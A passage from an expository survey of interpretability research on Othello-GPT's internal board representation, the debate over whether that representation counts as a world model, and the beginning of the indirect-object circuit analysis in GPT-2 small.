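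They also trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where accuracy was 90.8%. But editing this board did not change the one-layer network's predicted moves in the expected way. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full one.

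The architecture partly explains the one-layer result. After the only layer, the network rescales the vector and applies the unembedding, which takes weighted sums. A weighted sum can't apply a rule that requires both opposing discs in the middle and a disc of the player's own at the end. The network must have found its mostly legal moves in some other way, so researchers can decode a board that the network doesn't use.

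### Two objections to the edits

An edit may push the network into a state that it never reaches in an ordinary game, and its behaviour there may not reflect how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this can happen in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also found that three common methods cause such departures in real models, including one that shifts activations by the difference between two averages.

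A departure from natural activations does no harm if it has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, if $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ doesn't change what the weights $W$ compute. A departure is dangerous if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use but that happens to produce the expected answer. Othello edits always create a state that is unnatural in one respect, because the vector at the latest move encodes a board that contradicts the moves at earlier positions.

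Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often successful edits work through hidden pathways. In four pretrained language models, they planted pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which successes depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the edited activations that produced these false successes were, if anything, closer to the nearest natural activations than those that produced genuine ones. An edited activation that looks ordinary therefore doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

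Liu and Chen then ran a different test on the unmodified models. They restricted each later neuron to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task, but the researchers had barred that method from using the directions most likely to carry the real information. The test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

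None of these models plays Othello, but there are reasons to think that hidden pathways are less of a problem there. In Liu and Chen's tasks, a pathway only had to change which of two words the model chose, whereas in Othello it would have to produce the correct set of legal moves for each of many different boards, including unreachable ones. The edits that most often exploited the planted pathways also came from a search for whatever would change the model's answer, while the Othello probes were trained only to read the board.

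Baldwin's most drastic edit also makes it less likely that such edits work by a fragile accident. It replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the latest move with one calculated from the board of a different game, removing anything the board probe couldn't read. Baldwin expected incoherent predictions, but after replacements in the middle layers, the predictions closely matched the new board. Across about 28,000 replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5.

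The other objection is that a network can respond to the board without always relying on it. In Barez and colleagues' terms for patching, the Othello edits mostly test whether the represented board is sufficient to produce the matching moves. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) think many networks may combine an internal model with rules of thumb, and cite evidence that Othello-GPT does so.

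The low error counts answer part of this objection. During an edit, the original moves are still available at every earlier position. If the model also used those moves to make predictions without going through the represented board, it would keep proposing moves that the edit had made illegal, which would raise the error counts. But the researchers chose edits that worked well, and a strong enough edit could outweigh rules of thumb that contribute to the prediction in an ordinary game. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing all eight layers at once, as they did, may be stronger than necessary.

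## How Othello-GPT works out the board

Othello-GPT has too few layers to work out the board by replaying a whole game from its list of moves. Each step of a replay needs the colours that the previous step produced, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a replay would need as many layers as there are moves. The model has 8 layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

The network also processes every earlier position in the game, but that doesn't remove the limit. An attention head can read only what earlier layers wrote at those positions. Suppose that one layer were enough to turn the previous board and a new move into the new board. The board after the first move would be ready after one layer, the board after the second move after two layers, and the network would run out of layers at the eighth move. It must therefore combine information from many moves in parallel, and researchers have traced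 only part of how it does so. (Layer numbers from here on run from 0 to 7, as in the names of heads and neurons.)

### Finding the occupied squares

Identifying empty squares is the easy part, because an occupied square never becomes empty again. The network only has to detect which tokens occur in the list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer do this by broadcasting each move to later positions. If $e_m$ is the token vector for a move on square $m$, a head $h$ that attends to this move adds a multiple of

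$$\mathrm{played}_h(m) = W_O W_V\, e_m$$

to the residual stream. The researchers compared this vector with the probe's direction for "$m$ is empty". The two should point in opposite directions, and they nearly do: their cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, where −1 means exactly opposite. This comparison uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of games. In 1,000 test games, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it.

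*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note, traces the same mechanism through individual games. No head has to copy the latest move, because its token is already in the residual stream at that position. The first MLP appears to have one neuron for each playable square that activates only when the latest move is on that square. Head 0.2 copies the move before the latest one, and head 0.3 copies the move before that. Other heads attend to older moves and could copy them in the same way, but the note doesn't trace them individually.

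### Carrying the colours forward

Some of these heads attend to every second move, so they pick up only one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to "my" moves and others that attend only to "yours". Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, classified most of the network's heads as one or the other.

This division suits the mine/yours encoding, in which a disc's label changes with every move unless the disc flips. A head that attends an even number of moves back can copy the label unchanged, while one that attends an odd number back has to swap it. A single head can't do both, because the matrices that determine what it copies are fixed.

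Maar also found that the heads attend to nearly the same positions in the move list in every game, with less attention to older moves, so they can't look up the move that last flipped a particular disc. What they copy can still depend on the game, because the vectors at earlier positions already contain partly worked-out boards.

Those vectors also record which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect these discs, and the probes' F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, reached 97 out of 100. To test whether the network uses this information, they picked a flipped disc and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had kept its old colour. The network made 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the edit. The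 "flipped" direction therefore affects the network's predictions, but subtracting it removed only about 71% of the errors, whereas adding a colour direction in the earlier experiments removed about 96%.

A disc keeps the colour it got when it last flipped, so a record of flips helps determine its current colour. Maar proposes that the heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, with an especially strong contribution from positions where the disc flipped. Because older moves get less attention, the sum of these contributions is roughly the colour after the most recent flip. Maar calls this the previous colour circuit.

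One of Maar's examples shows how attention could supply the discs' old colours and the MLPs could then apply the latest flips. At position 19 of a game, the model's board had D3 as "yours" after layer 0. The attention heads in layer 1 changed it to "mine", the disc's colour before the latest move, possibly because D3 had flipped at position 16. The latest move had flipped it again. The MLP in the same layer then marked D3 as flipped and changed it back to "yours", which was correct.

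To test the attention half, Maar reduced the attention layers' input to the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions plus an average activation. Over 64,000 games, the colours written by the attention layers matched those in the unmodified network for 81.8% of occupied squares. With the "flipped" direction alone, 76.8% matched. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square, but Maar regards the circuit as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

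If later positions build on boards from earlier ones, training should shape the earlier boards to be useful later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. But the myopic network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so its weaker board might be a result of poorer training.

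### One neuron and its rule

The MLPs must still determine which discs a move has flipped. According to the "bag of heuristics" account, which interpretability researchers put forward in 2024, the network does this by adding up the results of many independent rules rather than following a single procedure. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is often, but not always, right.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one such rule in neuron 421 of layer 1, or L1N421. Squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 form a column that starts at the edge of the board. If the latest move is on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess because a disc on A4 often traps discs in the column below it, which then belong to the player who just moved, now the opponent.

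L1N421 gets its main positive input from the A4 token and from the layer-0 neuron that detects a move on A4. Another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, becomes active when someone plays A4 while B4 is still empty, and it suppresses L1N421. If B4 is already occupied, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry that information to the current position and keep L0N377 inactive, so L1N421 can activate.

The rule is incomplete. A move on A4 flips B4 and C4 only if both hold the opponent's discs and one of the mover's own discs lies beyond them, but the neuron responds to any discs on those squares. In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 was not "yours" after the move on A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one square was "mine" and the neuron shifted the model's representation of its colour in the wrong direction. Later computation corrected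 the error by layer 4 in all seven games.

The mechanism is unusually well documented for a single neuron, but it accounts for little of the computation. In the game where the analysis began, it explains 20–25% of the change in C4's colour between layers 0 and 1. The idea that the network contains a great many similar rules is a conjecture in the note.

Maar tested a stricter version of the idea and got a negative result. In the D3 example, neuron L1N1411 was responsible for the flip. Its weights suggest it responds when a new disc further down the diagonal traps D3 against a disc on C2. Maar defined a family of such rules, each specifying a disc at the end of a line, a direction and a number of discs to flip, and looked for the neurons that matched each rule. At each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced every other neuron's output with its average.

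If these neurons caused the flips, the flips should have survived. They survived no better than when Maar averaged out every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that most of the layer stayed intact. Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that the experiment covered only one family of rules and that the code might contain a bug.

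The result counts more against the idea that each exact flipping rule has its own neurons than against the idea that the network uses a collection of rough rules. L1N421 doesn't follow an exact flipping rule, and other parts of the network have to correct its mistakes. An experiment that keeps only the exact rules would remove both the rough rules and the corrections.

### Rules for legal moves

The evidence for rule neurons is stronger at the next stage, where the network turns the board into moves. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) broke the activations of an Othello model into separate directions in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* and examined what each one responded to. Directions for the latest move were common in the early layers, while directions for discs were common in the middle layers. The MLP in layer 5 had many directions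 for particular legal moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* used decision trees to search the whole network for rules. A decision tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, the researchers trained a tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions. A path through the tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine", which makes a move on the first square legal. If several paths end in high activations, the neuron responds when any of their rules holds.

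The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) in layer 5. The other neurons may follow rules too long to express in four questions, or no rules at all.

When the researchers replaced each well-explained neuron with the output of its tree, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the prediction.

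The researchers also ran a finer test of whether each neuron's rule was specific. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. If the rules are right, the move's probability should fall much more in the first kind of position than in the second.

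| Effect of removing the neurons | Their own pattern | The other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The effect is specific to the neurons' own pattern, but its size depends on the measure. The average fall is a little under twice as large for that pattern, and near-total loss is about four times as common. The researchers' headline figure of a 5- to 10-fold difference comes from the threshold measures and excludes the 12 playable squares nearest the centre, where the method worked poorly. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without its neurons, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

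### Shortcuts late in the game

Othello-GPT does not seem to derive its moves from a finished board every time. For each position in a game, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer from which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the unembedding matrix after each layer to find the earliest one at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

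Requiring all 64 squares to be correct could create this pattern by itself, since a move depends on only a few of them. But the trends were similar under less strict criteria.

They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might combine "empty" with a feature such as "surrounded by my discs" or "at the edge". But when they edited the board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the network made 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The represented board therefore still controls the predictions at this stage, even though the network doesn't always finish working it out before predicting moves. The network may run several circuits side by side, or make a rough prediction in the early layers and refine it with the board later.

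The probes also read the board less accurately near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the shortcuts make an accurate board unnecessary or the network learned shortcuts because the late board is hard to compute. Maar's measurements fit the second explanation somewhat better. In each layer, the board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets less accurate, as one would expect if longer games took more layers to work out. The shortcuts don't fully make up for the lost accuracy. *From States to Dynamics* found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises through the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

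### How rough rules can give an accurate board

Imperfect rules can combine to give an accurate board. If nine rules bear on the colour of one disc, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 98% of the time. The errors of the network's rules are surely not independent, but the network has an advantage over a simple vote because later layers can correct earlier ones, as they did after L1N421's errors.

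The separate contributions can also add up to a single board. To check for a second copy, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained a linear probe for each square on the activations after layer 5, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so at that layer the network has no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read. This explains how the board can have the orderly structure of squares and contents that Lee and colleagues found, even if the rules that produce it are untidy. The structure is in the directions the rules contribute to, and the edits work because later layers read those directions, whatever produced them.

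Some of the patchwork would be there even if the network applied the rules of Othello exactly. A program can use one loop to check lines of discs for every square and direction. An MLP has no such loop and isn't designed to reuse the same weights for different squares, so it needs separate neurons to check different lines at the same time. Hundreds of neurons that each respond to one small pattern could therefore be carrying out an exact method in parallel. The better evidence for rough rules is that L1N421 is active in positions where its rule gives the wrong answer, though very few neurons have been analyzed in this detail so far.

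## Whether the board representation is a world model

Researchers broadly agree that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board state and that editing this encoding changes the predicted moves. They disagree about whether this counts as a world model, partly because they use the term for at least three different things.

### Three definitions

On the weakest definition, a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the process that produced the data. For Othello, that state is the board. Chawla and colleagues adopt this definition, citing Millière and Buckner and Melanie Mitchell, and distinguish it from the sense common in reinforcement learning, where a world model predicts how a situation will change. They also edit the board representation to check that the network uses it, because the definition alone would cover information that the network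 never uses. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, add that the representation should ideally preserve the structure of what it represents, so that squares close together on the board are also close together in the model.

A stricter definition also requires a world model to include the rules by which the state changes. *From States to Dynamics* argues that world models are inherently dynamic, so decoding one board after another misses an essential part, which is how each board leads to the next. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, likewise define a world model as an internal state that changes roughly as the real one does and from which the model's predictions follow.

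By the strictest definition, from Vafa, Chang and colleagues' *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network has learned a world model if it relies on the states of that world when it learns something new from a little data. Their example is the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions, but Newton's mechanics could also answer questions about forces.

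The case for a world model in Othello-GPT can be set out in four steps:

1. The network's activations represent the board.
2. The network uses this representation to predict moves.
3. It updates the representation coherently, as the rules require.
4. A state that a network represents, uses and updates coherently is a world model.

### Is the board represented?

Yuan and Søgaard object to relying on probes for the first step, because a probe can pick up spurious correlations and doesn't show how the information is arranged as a whole, including which squares are near each other.

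They therefore trained models from seven families (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games and compared them. After training on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models that had first learned ordinary language often did worse than models trained from scratch.

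For the comparison, they gave two models the same games and collected the vectors from each model's last layer, $F_1$ and $F_2$. They then looked for a linear map $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

and measured the cosine similarity of the mapped vectors. In one version, they told the procedure which vectors came from the same position in the same game. In the other, it had to match the two sets of vectors without being given any pairs, which should work only if the sets have a similar overall shape. Similarities ranged from 69% to 93% with pairs and from 73% to 97% without them.

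Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but I-don't-need-a-board explanations remain.

Two networks that predict similar moves should have similar last-layer vectors whether or not either one tracks the board, because the prediction is computed directly from those vectors. The models in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The high similarity between their vectors is therefore weak evidence of a shared, accurate board. Garg's comparison with a board that ignores flips addresses the worry about spurious correlations more directly, as does the board-like arrangement of square vectors that Lee and colleagues found. The results from the seven families do show that near-perfect legal play is not limited to one small network.

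Chawla and colleagues found better evidence that the representation is abstract. They trained a network on Othello in two vocabularies, the second with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. When they rotated the network's activations at any layer but the last, partway through a game in the ordinary vocabulary, the network predicted nearly the right moves in the scrambled one.

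### One network, two sets of rules

The edits are the main evidence that the network uses the board. They also answer an objection from Vafa and colleagues, who point out that a probe can't show which of many decodable states a model relies on.

Chawla and colleagues made the question harder by training one network on two games at once. In one variant, the rule for legal moves is the same as in Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards. The input does not identify the game, so the best possible prediction combines the two. If $w_g$ is the probability of game $g$ given the moves so far, and $n_g$ is the number of moves now legal in it, the ideal probability of a move is the sum of $w_g / n_g$ over the games in which that move is legal.

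On a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction, the network scored 0.99 on Othello and 0.98 on the variant.

The model uses largely the same board representation for both games. In most layers the probe directions for the two games nearly coincide, and by the last layer they differ most for the squares on which the games most often disagree. A short path through layers 4 and 5 (counting from 1) carries a signal for which game is being played. The researchers pushed this signal towards one game or the other before any move had shown which game it was. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games, Othello's share was 0.48 without a push, 0.68 with a push towards Othello and 0.01 with a push towards the variant. Pushing a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

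This is evidence that the network uses the board and updates it coherently, because a fixed association between moves and discs couldn't work for two games with different flips. But the network maintains a board only where training rewards it. In the variant where trapped discs disappear, long games that are also legal in Othello almost never come up. On such games, probes read Othello's board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's with only about 67%.

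### Does the board follow the rules?

*From States to Dynamics* tests the updating more directly. The researchers took 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. They compared how strongly a probe read the disc as "mine" rather than "theirs" after each move. The two readings differed by 14 logits on average, so the represented disc changes colour when the rules require it.

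They also tested the model on games with an illegal move, which never occurred in training. They replaced one move in a legal game with one of three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square where it traps nothing, or a move that only the opponent could legally make. A linear probe on the activations after layer 5 (counting from 0) distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds with 78% accuracy (chance is 25%).

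Illegal moves are also very improbable, so the first probe might be detecting low probability rather than a broken rule. It would be hard to distinguish the three kinds by probability alone, so the second result is more interesting.

The researchers also tried to detect violations without labels, from the distance that the activation vector $z_t$ moves at each turn:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2.$$

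The vector tends to move less than usual after an illegal move. A score based on this tendency ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with the activations rewritten by the best of eight sparse autoencoders. Scores for legal and illegal moves overlap so much that the threshold the researchers chose for the raw activations wrongly flagged 37% of legal moves. Because the researchers did not edit the activations, these results show that illegal moves affect the activations but do not show whether the network uses that information.

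When the network generated 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 885 were legal throughout. About one game in nine therefore contained an illegal move, even though errors on any single move are rare. (The 7.1% that the study gives for move 58 is also, according to its appendix, a probability accumulated over the game and not the chance of an error on that move.)

The strongest objection to coherent updating concerns the network trained on championship games. According to *From States to Dynamics*, Vafa and other researchers found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that this network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not fail in this way, so the claim of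 coherent updating holds much better for it than for Othello models in general.

### Learning something new

Vafa and colleagues (2025) dispute the last step, the claim that representing, using and updating a state is enough for a world model. They argue that 100 examples never determine a rule, so any learner has to extrapolate, and how it extrapolates shows what it treats as relevant. If a network has learned the board as its model of Othello, it should extrapolate according to the board.

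The openings "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" end with the same discs on the same squares. Suppose that someone labels every board 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then trains the network on the labels of a few boards. Nobody can predict the label of a new board, but the network should guess the same label after both openings.

The experiment follows this idea:

1. The researchers create 100 small datasets, each with 100 move sequences and random labels. Sequences that lead to the same board always get the same label.
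2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continue its training on the new task.
3. They give every copy the same held-out sequences and record its predictions.
4. They check how often the copies give two sequences the same label, separately for pairs with the same board and pairs with different boards.

Let $\phi(X)$ be the board after sequence $X$, and $\hat m_D(X)$ the label predicted by the copy trained on dataset $D$. The two measures are

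$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

R-IB is high if the network treats sequences with the same board alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes different boards. Both are necessary, because a network that always outputs 1 would get a perfect R-IB. The researchers rescale them so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They also chose test sequences that are all reorderings of the same moves, so a network couldn't do well using only which squares had been played.

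They tested a transformer and four other kinds of sequence network. The "untrained" networks started fine-tuning with random weights and had not seen any Othello.

| Network | Legal top predictions | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
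| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. The other networks got better at the first and worse at the second. With 500 fine-tuning examples instead of 100, the transformer got better at telling different boards apart (its D-IB rose to 0.85) but worse at treating identical boards alike (its R-IB fell to 0.58).

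The researchers suspect that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, since training rewarded only those. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong in places but still had the right set of legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was also lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for boards with different legal moves (0.63). But this grouping can explain only a small part of the poor result, because the D-IB for boards with different legal moves is almost identical to the overall D-IB. The transformer therefore also confuses many boards that it would have to distinguish in play.

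A similar experiment with planets shows why Vafa and colleagues care about the strict definition. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for a formula that fitted the model's answers. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three didn't include distance.

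Othello training gives the networks something useful about the board that transfers to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three sensible questions about the board, and Othello training helped. It raised the transformer's accuracy at predicting whether black or white had more discs from 75% to 96%. The network doesn't rely on the board when it learns arbitrary labels, but those labels covered only the first ten moves of the game.

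### Why the edits can still work

The move sequences "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" produce the same board but different activations, because the activations also encode the latest move, which discs it flipped and traces of earlier moves. Training on millions of games has made the later layers use the board information in these activations to predict moves. Editing that board information tests those trained layers. Fine-tuning on 100 random labels instead trains the network to produce a new output, and the labels do not favour the board over the latest move. The network can therefore rely on the board for legal moves and on something else for the new task.

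Vafa and colleagues also trained a different network, a 12-layer transformer rather than the 8-layer Othello-GPT on which researchers made most of the edits. They deliberately studied how it learns instead of what its activations contain.

Their result therefore shows that the first three steps don't add up to a world model in the strict sense, but it doesn't refute any of those steps. A defender of the weaker definitions can reply that a person learning 100 arbitrary labels might also rely on the last move played, and nobody would conclude that this person couldn't see the board. That reply is less convincing if the question is whether a model will apply what it has learned to new problems, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to measure.

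### Cards the model can't see

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely. In poker they don't determine the other players' cards, so a world model would have to represent how likely each possible set of hidden cards is. Kamel and colleagues call this a belief state. If $z$ stands for the hidden cards and $h_t$ for everything the model has seen, the right prediction is an average over the possibilities:

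$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t).$$

For Othello, $p(z \mid h_t)$ assigns probability 1 to a single board. For poker, it is spread over many values of $z$ and should shift when an opponent raises or folds.

The researchers trained a network with GPT-2's architecture to fill in missing parts of the records of over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They first probed for the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, which follows from that player's cards and the shared cards on the table. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%.

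They then hid every private hand except the first player's and trained a two-layer probe to read that player's equity, the estimated chance of winning. The probe's output correlated with the estimates at 0.59, accounting for about a third of the variance.

This falls well short of showing that the network has beliefs about hidden cards. A player with two aces has a good chance of winning against most hands, and a probe could compute that from the aces alone. The probe also read equity best in the early layers, as one would expect if it relied on visible cards. Kamel and colleagues derive that predictions should be a linear function of the belief state, but they tested equity with a nonlinear probe, which can do some of the computation itself. They report no edits. A stronger test would keep the visible cards fixed, change only an opponent's bets, and check whether the represented probabilities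 of that opponent's cards shift in the right direction.

### Does the network understand Othello?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can have meaning for a system that only relates them to other symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Yuan and Søgaard present their Othello models as a counterexample, because the models learn where the squares are without ever seeing a board.

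A sceptic can reasonably reply that the procedure maps one model's vectors onto another's, and both models were trained only on moves, so agreement between them doesn't connect either one to a physical board. It is also unclear what else there would be to connect to, since Othello is an abstract game that the moves describe completely.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, avoids the dispute about meaning by proposing a deliberately thin notion of understanding. A system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is linked to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable predictions. This understanding comes in degrees, and a system that merely memorises its data has none. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet these conditions, but that their understanding is fractured. It tends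 to consist of fragments that work locally instead of a few general principles, and it often uses variables that people don't find natural.

Othello-GPT fits this description well. Its board representation supports accurate predictions even after researchers edit it, and the model isn't just a store of memorised games. But the rules that researchers have traced inside it are local and sometimes wrong. It also records pieces as "mine" and "yours" where a human observer would record black and white, though this needn't be a defect.

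Someone who reserves "understanding" for the ability to apply a principle to a new problem will put more weight on the random-label experiments and conclude that the network lacks understanding. Freeborn's account doesn't rule out this conclusion, because it isn't meant to cover the stronger kinds of understanding found in science. Freeborn also warns against applying conclusions directly to language models. For these, researchers have to ask first whether a model understands the language, and then whether this gives it any understanding of the world the language describes.

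## The circuit that identifies the indirect object in GPT-2 small

Researchers built Othello-GPT to study it, whereas GPT-2 small is a general language model that OpenAI trained on ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues wanted to trace one of GPT-2 small's behaviours from input to output. Their task uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject.

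A simple procedure solves the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

This procedure needs no knowledge of grammar, or of what giving someone a drink involves. The researchers made their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects, with the first two names in either order. They used only single-token words so that two versions of a sentence line up position by position.

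Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Softmax exponentiates logits to get probabilities, so "Mary" is $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1. It preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases and gave it an average probability of 49%. Most of the remaining probability must go to other words, such as "the". The logit difference doesn't depend on these words, so it measures the model's preference between the two names, not how likely it is to produce either one.

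### Running a circuit by itself

A forward pass can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In this study, each node is one attention head at one token position. To run a circuit alone, the researchers use mean ablation, which replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over a set of reference sentences.

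The reference sentences use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Because each name occurs only once, none is the obvious answer.

Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little information. If a head detects repeated names, its average over those sentences no longer shows which name occurred twice, but it still shows that one did, because every sentence in the set repeats a name. The researchers made this mistake in an early version of the work and found that knocking out the heads that detect repetition had little effect.

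They also took a separate average for each template. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another, so an average across templates would have destroyed grammatical information unrelated to the choice of name.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components depend on it. Changing a head's output can affect everything downstream, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out.

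*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates the problem with three nodes, where A affects B both directly and through C. Suppose $C = 3A$ and $B = 2A + C$. Lowering A from 1 to 0 lowers B from 5 to 0, which is the total effect. If C is held at its old value of 3, B falls only to 3. The direct effect is therefore 2, and the indirect effect is 3.

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two in a transformer. Say they want to know whether head 7.9 directly affects the query of head 9.9, the vector that determines where 9.9 attends. They run the model four times:

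1. They run it on the original sentence and store all the activations.
2. They run it on the matching sentence with three unrelated names and store those activations too.
3. They run the original sentence again and hold every head at its stored output from the first run, except 7.9, which gets its output from the second. The MLPs recompute as usual. The researchers store the query that 9.9 would compute from this input.
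4. They run the original sentence once more, replace only 9.9's query with the stored one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

In the third run, no other head can respond to the change in 7.9, so the change reaches 9.9 only through the residual stream and the MLPs. If the logit difference drops in the fourth run, the path from 7.9 to 9.9's query carries information that the answer depends on. The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

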